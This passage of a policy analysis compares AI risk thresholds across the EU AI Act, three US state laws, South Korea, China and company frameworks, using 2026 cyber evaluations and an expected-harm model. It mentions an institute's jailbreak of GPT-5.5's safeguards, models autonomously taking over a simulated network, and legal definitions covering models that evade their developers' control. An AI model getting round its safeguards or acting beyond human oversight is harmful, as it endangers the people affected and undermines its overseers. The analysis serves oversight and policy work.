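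The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can therefore consider exposure, which a compute threshold doesn't measure. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

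### The trouble with counting operations

A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training a language model at six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are the learned numbers in the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. If Larch's chatbot has 150 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 150 billion × 20 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

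This is above the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois, which is ten times higher. The Illinois bill also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. If Larch adds 9 × 10^25 operations of later training, the total reaches 1.08 × 10^26 and the model crosses the states' threshold too. Larch could do all of this without learning whether the model helps people attack a waterworks.

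One objection to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is that it will soon include too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the Act, raised this objection when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. They had written it for about five to fifteen providers at the frontier, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years as training runs grow. Many of those models would lag behind the best ones, and so would not have high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them.

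The chairs suggested raising the threshold or exploring measures based on capability. The Act already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the number was still 10^25 in July 2026.

A higher threshold would exclude more small but dangerous models. The EU can correct for this by designating models below the threshold. The state laws define a frontier model by compute alone, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside them however capable it is.

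A count of training operations also excludes the computing power a model uses to answer a question, which can be considerable for a difficult problem. Under the code of practice, developers should consider this power in their risk assessments because it affects what a model can do. Developers can also use a fraction of the compute to train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model may learn much of what the large one can do.

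These objections matter less where compute is only a first filter. The EU threshold works roughly that way, because a provider can contest it and the detailed risk assessment comes afterward.

### Risk tiers in the EU's code of practice

Providers of systemic-risk models can use the code's safety and security chapter to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding implementing act, and its preamble describes their legal effect as limited.

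Each signatory writes a framework with tiers for systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although a company can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company also describes which safeguards each tier will require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

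For some risks, a company may use another kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable. It must use tiers for the four risks the code specifies: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This requirement probably explains why Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation that its Responsible Scaling Policy lacks.

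Larch might set one tier at ten points of uplift and another, not yet reached, at forty. It would then estimate the probability and severity of harm from its model. The code accepts these estimates as figures, such as a percentage range and a sum in euros, or as a word like "moderate". Larch must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back or restrict the model, strengthen the safeguards and assess it again.

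But Larch itself decides what is acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies have to fix their criteria in advance, which stops them from relaxing their tolerance just before a release. This helps, but it doesn't bring two companies' tolerances closer together. Alder could set its tier at twenty-five points, justify that choice and also comply, unless the EU's AI Office found the tier inappropriate. Companies can also revise their frameworks, as long as they explain the changes in a log and give the AI Office the new version.

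A signatory need not meet the code's commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, on the reasoning that thieves would gain little by stealing it. This baseline rises when a company publishes the weights of a more capable model, which can free many other companies from the commitment.

The code may still lead to some shared numbers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed combining different companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view. But a combined date for reaching "the next tier" would mean little if each company defined that tier differently.

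The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can ask for documents, run its own evaluations and order a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can request that the provider withdraw a model. Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

National authorities supervise most uses of AI, but since the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises systems built by the same corporate group that built the underlying model. The AI Office would supervise Larch's own chatbot, while a national regulator would normally supervise hiring software that another company built on Larch's model.

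### California's two-part test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its tiers mainly classify developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

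All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents and, when they release a model, publish a short report on matters such as its intended uses. Large ones must also publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from using their models internally. If Larch trained a model above the threshold but earned only $40 million a year, it would not need a framework. If a large company then bought Larch, the additional duties would apply to the same model because affiliates' revenue counts.

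The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* mentions the law's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The fuller wording is easiest to follow in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill that preceded the final Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the final law closely follows California's definitions and thresholds.

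Under that definition, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

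Many cases that worry the companies don't fit this definition. The definition requires an absence of human oversight, so an attack on a waterworks that a person directs with the help of Larch's model doesn't qualify, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic's Tier 1 for cyberattacks, which covers help for operations that still need people at scale, is therefore mostly outside this part of the law. The definition also doesn't add up smaller harms. If five hundred autonomous attacks each caused $2 million in damage, the total would be $1 billion, but none would count as a catastrophe.

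In other respects, the law is broader than a company's definition. An attack that killed sixty people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. The law also disregards information that is available in a similar form from another source, but only if that source is not a foundation model, the broad type of AI model to which these laws apply. So Larch could not excuse its model's answer by showing that Alder's chatbot gives the same one.

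The law's definition puts a number on the size of a harm but sets no minimum probability. A risk must be "foreseeable and material", but one developer might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance material and another might not.

### A developer's own framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, rather than setting one threshold for all developers. These thresholds can have several tiers. The developer must comply with what it wrote. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

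This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. If Larch promised to add safeguards at ten points of uplift, that promise would become enforceable, but Alder could promise them at thirty and still comply with the same law. Because a company that promises little has less to violate, the law may give cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague thresholds.

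Disclosure rules limit that incentive somewhat. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see if the framework has been weakened. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. But it can still legally loosen a threshold if it does so openly.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53's basic approach. AI companies have much of the technical expertise, and a legislature that sets detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence and gives the state some power to check it. The report treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says it should not be the last step. This is a reasonable case for starting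 without a common threshold, though it depends on companies disclosing enough for others to compare their results.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said it would bar the release of models that posed certain risks. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and it identified large developers by how much they had spent on training compute. Its fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

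Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and aligned New York closely with California. New York adopted the $500 million revenue test and the figure of 50 people, dropped the ban on risky releases, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in its financial regulator. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

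The two states achieved a kind of harmonization in a few months. But New York gave up its only direct limit on releasing a model, and their shared standard now mainly requires disclosure.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt this template. Its law also starts on January 1, 2027, with some duties following a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The later duties include a new requirement that every large developer hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the developer complies with the law. In the engrossed bill, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents and examines the developer's internal controls, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.

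An audit like this can confirm that Larch applied its ten-point threshold as promised, without determining whether ten points was a sensible choice or whether Larch's model is more dangerous than Alder's.

The Illinois bill also has a form of mutual recognition. A developer could comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state had designated as equivalent or stricter. To qualify, the federal rules would have to require comparable incident reports and independent audits. Congress has not yet enacted a frontier AI law that could qualify.

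KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls them part of an emerging patchwork. The laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds to decide which developers are covered, so on coverage they are closer to a national standard. "Patchwork" better describes the duties, because deadlines, agencies and audit rules differ between states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that in all three states, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens can't sue under it.

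### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the EU's law, it has one category based on use and another based on compute. The use category, "high-impact" AI, covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, such as health care, hiring and drinking water. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results.

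Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria on how advanced and risky they are. Their developers have to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and prepare for incidents. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act but announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

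In September 2025, a national standards committee issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. It has five risk grades, from low to extremely severe, based on the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Because the grade depends on both capability and exposure, it is closer to a measure of expected harm than a compute threshold is. But the framework gives no numerical cut-offs, so two assessors could easily grade the same system differently.

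### The legal scales side by side

| Regime | What it measures | What it classifies | Cut-off | Main duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, uses | Intended purpose, and safeguards for some bans | AI systems and practices | Legal lists of banned, high-risk and transparency cases | Avoid banned uses, disclose AI where required, and meet high-risk requirements from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly national authorities, with the AI Office for some systems |
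| EU AI Act, models | Capability relative to the best models, with compute as a proxy, or equivalent impact | General-purpose models | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or designation | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Capabilities, plus other measures if the company chooses | Systemic risks from a signatory's model | Set by each company | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria | AI Office, through the Act |
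| California, SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Developers and their models | More than 10^26 operations, and more than $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Publish reports and, for large developers, follow their own safety framework | State attorney general |
| New York, amended RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Training compute and revenue | Developers and their models | Same as California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | State attorney general |
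| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Training compute and revenue | Developers and their models | Same as California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | State attorney general |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, uses | Field of use and possible effect on people | AI systems | Legal list of high-impact fields | Manage risks, provide human oversight and explain results | Ministry of Science and ICT |
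| South Korea, AI Basic Act, advanced systems | Training compute, with further criteria | AI systems | At least 10^26 operations, plus the further criteria | Assess and reduce risks and prepare for incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China, Framework 2.0 | Setting, level of intelligence and scale of use | AI systems and their applications | Five grades without numerical cut-offs | Voluntary guidance on safeguards | None for the framework itself |

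## What happens when one model is judged on several scales?

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model that could take over a simulated company network without human help, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI rated its model High for cyber risk and released it with extra safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, yet Anthropic did not release its model to the general public.

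### The April 2026 test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built the network and called it "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 linked steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates this would take a person 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

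OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. Its score differs between reports, and so does the score for Mythos Preview, because the institute later tested a newer version of the same model.

| Source of the result | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10, given as the highest score on record |
| The institute's results of late April | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
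| The institute's later round | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10, newer version |

The middle row comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the last from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 attempts with the newer Mythos version's 6 in 10. Those results come from different rounds, and the gap between them is wider than the gap within either round. Ten attempts also give an imprecise estimate. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

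The network was an easy target in some ways, because the attacker started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On shorter hacking tasks, it judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested, though the lead was within the margin of error. These results don't establish that either model was the better hacker.

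### What the two companies did

OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 High, and neither had completed the 32-step attack. GPT-5.5 completed it and stayed in the same tier, so High covered quite a wide range of ability.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical by having it work for days at a time on widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. The model found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this mostly to the model's poor judgment about which flaws to pursue, and rated it below Critical.

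OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to the public with several layers of protection. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used other models to check conversations about cybersecurity, and blocked ordinary users from large-scale automated searches for flaws. Verified security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions. The AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI made changes, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

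Anthropic restricted access far more, giving Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work, under a program called Project Glasswing. According to a footnote in the model's system card, this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." Anthropic therefore applied safeguards without a threshold that required them. But ARI, an American AI policy group, called the decision responsible "yet ultimately voluntary" and saw little that would compel the next developer to do the same.

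Within that small group, Anthropic's filters were looser than OpenAI's. Anthropic monitored conversations for clearly prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, risky uses such as developing exploits, and routine uses such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of them, so that the partners could use the model fully. For models on general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the risky ones. OpenAI would therefore have ranked as the stricter company if safeguards were compared only by filters, but Anthropic would have ranked first if they were compared only by access.

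### Each model on the other scales

Mythos Preview might have reached Critical on OpenAI's scale. One way a model can reach that tier is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention. Anthropic reported that its model could find such flaws in major operating systems and browsers with very little human steering, and often turn them into working demonstrations. Those demonstrations may fall short of the exploits "of all severity levels" in OpenAI's definition, so an assessor could defend a rating of Critical or a lower one.

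A third scale would probably have put both models in the same tier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample text for companies that follow the EU's code of practice. A model reaches the sample cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. The institute had six tasks of about that length or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a tight limit on how much text each model could process. Six tasks are weak evidence for assigning a tier, and most of the expert times were estimates. METR's tier is also not binding, since companies are free to write different ones.

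EU law doesn't distinguish between the two models the way the companies did. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees little doubt that Mythos is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. GPT-5.5 presumably is too. A company that has signed the code of practice must finish its full risk assessment two weeks before it puts such a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic could both comply while making opposite decisions about public access.

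### An invented model on six scales

Both of those models were near the frontier. An ordinary commercial product can get even more varied verdicts.

Suppose a company called Rowan trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it inside a program that ranks job applicants. Rowan earns $2 billion a year. It also runs a trial in which science graduates plan how to produce a known biological agent, and experts grade each plan pass or fail. The pass rate is 10% with only the tools of 2021, 14% with the best AI models of 2023, and 24% with Rowan's model. The model gives no useful help with deploying a weapon.

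The table applies two EU scales, California's law and three company frameworks to this model, as though Rowan had adopted each company's wording.

| Scale | Fact that decides the tier | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Training compute above 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and protect the weights |
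| EU AI Act, uses | Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses | High-risk | Meet the requirements for hiring systems from December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute below 10^26 operations | Not covered | Nothing under this law, despite Rowan's revenue |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A gain of 14 points over the tools of 2021 in creating a known threat | Probably High | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
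| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Help with making a weapon but not with deploying it | Probably below the threshold for known weapons | No safeguards required, though Anthropic has applied them in doubtful cases |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Added expected harm, which the trial measures only in part | Undecided | Estimate how many people would try, and how much damage they would do |

"High" appears twice in this table for unrelated reasons. The EU's rating depends on the model's use in hiring, while OpenAI's depends on its knowledge of biology. An employer who read only the labels might reasonably think that the two assessors had agreed.

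The verdicts also change for different reasons. If Rowan gave up the hiring program and sold its model as a translation tool, the model would probably leave the EU's high-risk category, and the other verdicts would stay the same. If Rowan added 6 × 10^25 operations of training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and California would treat Rowan as a large frontier developer, even if the model's score in the biology trial stayed at 24%. Publishing the weights wouldn't change that score either, but it would probably raise the expected harm used in Google DeepMind's threshold.

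The two middle verdicts include "probably" because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the number of points at which help becomes "meaningful" or "significant". A cautious assessor could call 14 points High, while a less cautious one could point out that three quarters of the graduates still failed.

### Seven kinds of conflict

The April models and Rowan's model run into seven kinds of conflict. A crosswalk could settle some of them.

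| Conflict | Example | Could a crosswalk fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing category | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold | Only where another document by the same company fills the gap |
| Capability against outcome | OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's on added expected harm | No, because the conversion needs data on attempts and damage |
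| Different baselines | Rowan's model adds 14 points over the tools of 2021 but 10 over those of 2023 | Yes for fixed baselines, no for moving ones |
| Different units classified | The EU rates Rowan's model and its hiring program separately, and California's duties depend on the developer | Yes, if every row names the unit |
| Different sizes of harm | A catastrophe may mean more than 50 deaths or a threat to human existence | No |
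| Different duties | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview | No |
| Different judges | Companies apply their own thresholds, while the European Commission can reject a company's argument | No |

Some of these problems are mainly about wording. OpenAI's "novice" and Anthropic's person with a basic technical background are nearly the same, so a crosswalk could match them. It could also have separate rows for help making weapons and help deploying them, so that OpenAI's and Anthropic's verdicts on Rowan's model would no longer look like a disagreement about biology. Anthropic has proposed a similar fix for jailbreaks, a common severity scale that would let companies and governments describe them consistently.

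Whether a category is missing can also depend partly on which document one reads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) reported that every member company had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. For Anthropic, one of the members, this is now true only because its compliance framework includes cyber tiers. A crosswalk could cite those tiers if it made clear that they come from the compliance framework rather than the voluntary policy.

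Predicting an outcome from a capability requires data that Rowan's trial doesn't provide, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Two careful analysts could agree on the acceptable level of harm and still put the model on different sides of Google DeepMind's threshold because their estimates of that number differed.

Companies measure models against different baselines. In its biology tests, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's help with what people could do using the tools of 2023, while OpenAI's threshold refers to the tools of 2021. Anyone could resolve that difference by running both comparisons and publishing both results. But Meta's baseline moves, so a rival's release could shrink Rowan's result to almost nothing. A conversion table can't reconcile fixed and moving baselines, because the companies using them disagree about whether a developer is responsible for a danger that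 someone else has already created.

The plainest disagreement about acceptable risk is over how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and it can arise within a single document. The Mythos Preview system card uses Anthropic's own definition of catastrophic risk for the company's voluntary policy and another with a much lower threshold, close to California's, for legal compliance. Anthropic concluded under the voluntary policy that catastrophic risks remained low. A reader assuming the legal definition would take this as a much stronger assurance than Anthropic gave.

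The duties a company attaches to a risk level also reflect its choices about risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought defenders should get access to strong hacking models before attackers did. OpenAI was willing to rely on filters to keep attackers out of a public product, but in April Anthropic was not. Matching OpenAI's "High" to a level at Anthropic would have hidden this difference, because the two companies would still have done different things at that level.

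### Who decides what a threshold means

Who judges a model matters because thresholds leave room for interpretation. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper biological threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors create and deploy novel weapons. The company admitted in the Mythos Preview card that, read very literally, this described Mythos Preview and many other models, since they made threat actors generally more productive. Anthropic took the threshold to mean much greater help, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and found that the model had not crossed it. A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision on such questions.

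That interpretation is defensible, because if general productivity counted, a search engine might cross the threshold, and the tier would no longer separate dangerous models from useful ones. But an outside judge bound by the published wording could have ruled the other way.

Anthropic changed the wording the following month and called the change a clarification. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that Anthropic had weakened its policy. The new wording excludes help that the old wording covered, so thezvi is right about its effect, even if the new wording matches what Anthropic had always meant.

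ARI warned that ambiguous language in a framework can let a developer put release ahead of its own safeguards. It cited an allegation that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex after the model reached High. Harmonizing the wording of the thresholds would not settle such disputes as long as each company interprets its own framework.

### Whether the conflicts persisted in autumn 2026

OpenAI kept its next generation of models, GPT-5.6, in the High cyber tier because the strongest versions could find flaws and build parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete one against hardened targets. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical.

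Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which placed both models in Tier 1, the lower of the company's two cyber tiers. The Responsible Scaling Policy still had no cyber threshold, although Anthropic (2026) had proposed in June that the US government require developers to test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations.

So in the same week, one company's best public model was in the top tier of its scale and the other's was one step below the top. The companies' precautions were more alike than these labels suggest. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited Astra to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, blocked it from creating exploits, and planned to let trusted users do more advanced work later. Anthropic likewise blocked risky cyber tasks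 in Fable 5.1 and gave vetted users Mythos 5.1. The conflict over duties had narrowed since April, when one company chose a public release and the other did not.

The conflict over tiers was still unresolved. Astra may simply have been better at hacking than Mythos 5.1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but Mythos 5.1 did almost as well on Anthropic's Firefox test. The tests are different, and even on the same test, scores this close to the maximum would be little evidence of which model was ahead.

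Another possible explanation is that the companies define their tiers differently. OpenAI assessed Astra against the two conditions for Critical. Either is enough, and only one requires novel strategies. Anthropic's Tier 2 always requires new offensive methods, which the company had not yet seen from Mythos 5.1. A model that found hundreds of unknown flaws with familiar techniques could therefore be Critical at OpenAI and Tier 1 at Anthropic. A crosswalk that paired Critical with Tier 2 because both are top tiers would misclassify that model.

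## Can thresholds for misuse be converted into a common measure of expected harm?

An assessor could estimate how much harm a model would add in a year instead of matching one company's tiers with another's. This would put OpenAI's capability thresholds and Google DeepMind's harm-based threshold on the same scale. Anterola and colleagues tried this in July 2026 for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, they estimated the harm in dollars and proposed a common floor, but they based the floor on a test result rather than on the dollar estimate. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to do either.

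In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended expected harm as the unit for misuse thresholds, mainly to guide where capability thresholds are set. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for estimating expected harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies those steps to nine kinds of cyberattack.

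### From a test score to a yearly harm

An analyst using the six steps first chooses some attack scenarios and splits each into quantities to estimate, such as the number of attackers and the damage from a successful attack. The analyst then estimates those quantities for attackers without AI, which gives the baseline, and chooses a test that indicates how capable a model is. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score on that test, and a computer combines their answers into a range for the total harm.

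The result is a statement that people can check, such as a 10% chance of more than $5 billion in damage a year. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and that doesn't happen, there was a mistake in the modeling. Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would catch bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and one scenario.

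Anterola and colleagues use a simpler version with single figures instead of ranges. They write the harm a model adds as

added harm = s × Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

As in the waterworks example, N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. The exposure factor for the type of release is s. The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without AI. The sum runs over pathways, each being one type of attack by one type of attacker.

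### The cyber estimate

The calculation starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and drew on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes the cost of defense but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

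They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each:

50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion.

They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They assume 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the extra ones succeed, because the newer version of Mythos Preview took over the UK institute's simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts:

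5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

Adding up all ten pathways gives about $67.9 billion a year.

| Attackers and typical crimes | Baseline harm a year | Harm added by public access |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled: phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Somewhat organized: email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Skilled groups: ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
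| Highly skilled: attacks on hardened organizations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| State-level: attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | About $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The first two rows contribute 73% of the added harm, so most of the total comes from common crimes that each do little damage. The companies, however, wrote their cyber thresholds with large attacks on defended targets in mind. Anterola and colleagues warn that this pattern reflects a modeling choice, because they picked the inputs for each pathway to make the baseline total $500 billion.

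### How much access is acceptable?

The next step is to multiply the added harm by the exposure factor for each kind of release. The paper's benchmark is $1 billion a year, taken from the damage figure in California's SB 53.

| Release | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year | Range, for baselines of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 200% | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
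| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | Near zero | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

To stay under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what it would be with public access. At the ends of the baseline's confidence interval, the figure would be about 7% or 0.7%.

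Unlike a crosswalk, this comparison can rank OpenAI's filtered public release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 against Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. On the paper's assumptions, a model at GPT-5.5's level would add $55.9 billion a year in expected harm with unfiltered public access. With the filters in the table, that falls to roughly $33 billion, about a hundred times the figure for Mythos Preview with vetted customers. The ranking depends far more on access than on the models' relative hacking ability.

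But the exposure percentages are guesses, because nobody has published measurements of how often criminals get past customer vetting, evade monitoring or steal an account at an AI company. Vetted access passes the $1 billion test only because Anterola and colleagues assumed that vetting excludes 99.9% of the exposure to low-skilled attackers and 91% of the exposure to state-level ones. If vetting let through a little more than three times as much exposure as they assumed, vetted access would fail the test. They therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and don't argue that any company has reached it.

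### A floor that doesn't depend on the dollars

The proposed floor is much simpler than the calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes all 32 steps of the UK institute's simulated attack in at least one attempt. Every company would run the test with the same supporting software, a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and a number of attempts fixed in advance.

Anterola and colleagues chose this simulated network test using three criteria from Murray and colleagues: a test should still separate strong models from weak ones, have the research community's acceptance, and measure something close to the real danger. They rejected the older Cybench test because the best models already scored about 93%. The simulated network still separated models and was closer to a real attack. It was less widely accepted, because several companies had used Cybench but no independent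 group had yet replicated the institute's results.

Anterola and colleagues prefer "above zero" to a cutoff such as 5% because any particular percentage would be debatable. No model had completed the attack before 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed all 15 attempts. The first completions were a visible change in what models could do. Anterola and colleagues write that they would keep the floor even if they had to revise every dollar figure.

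The threshold comes from a shared test and has to be justified without the dollar figures, which don't lead to it. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completes the network would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm with public access, assuming it helps low-skilled criminals as much as Mythos Preview does. A $1 billion limit would therefore apply well before a model first completes the network. The harm estimate does show why access matters.

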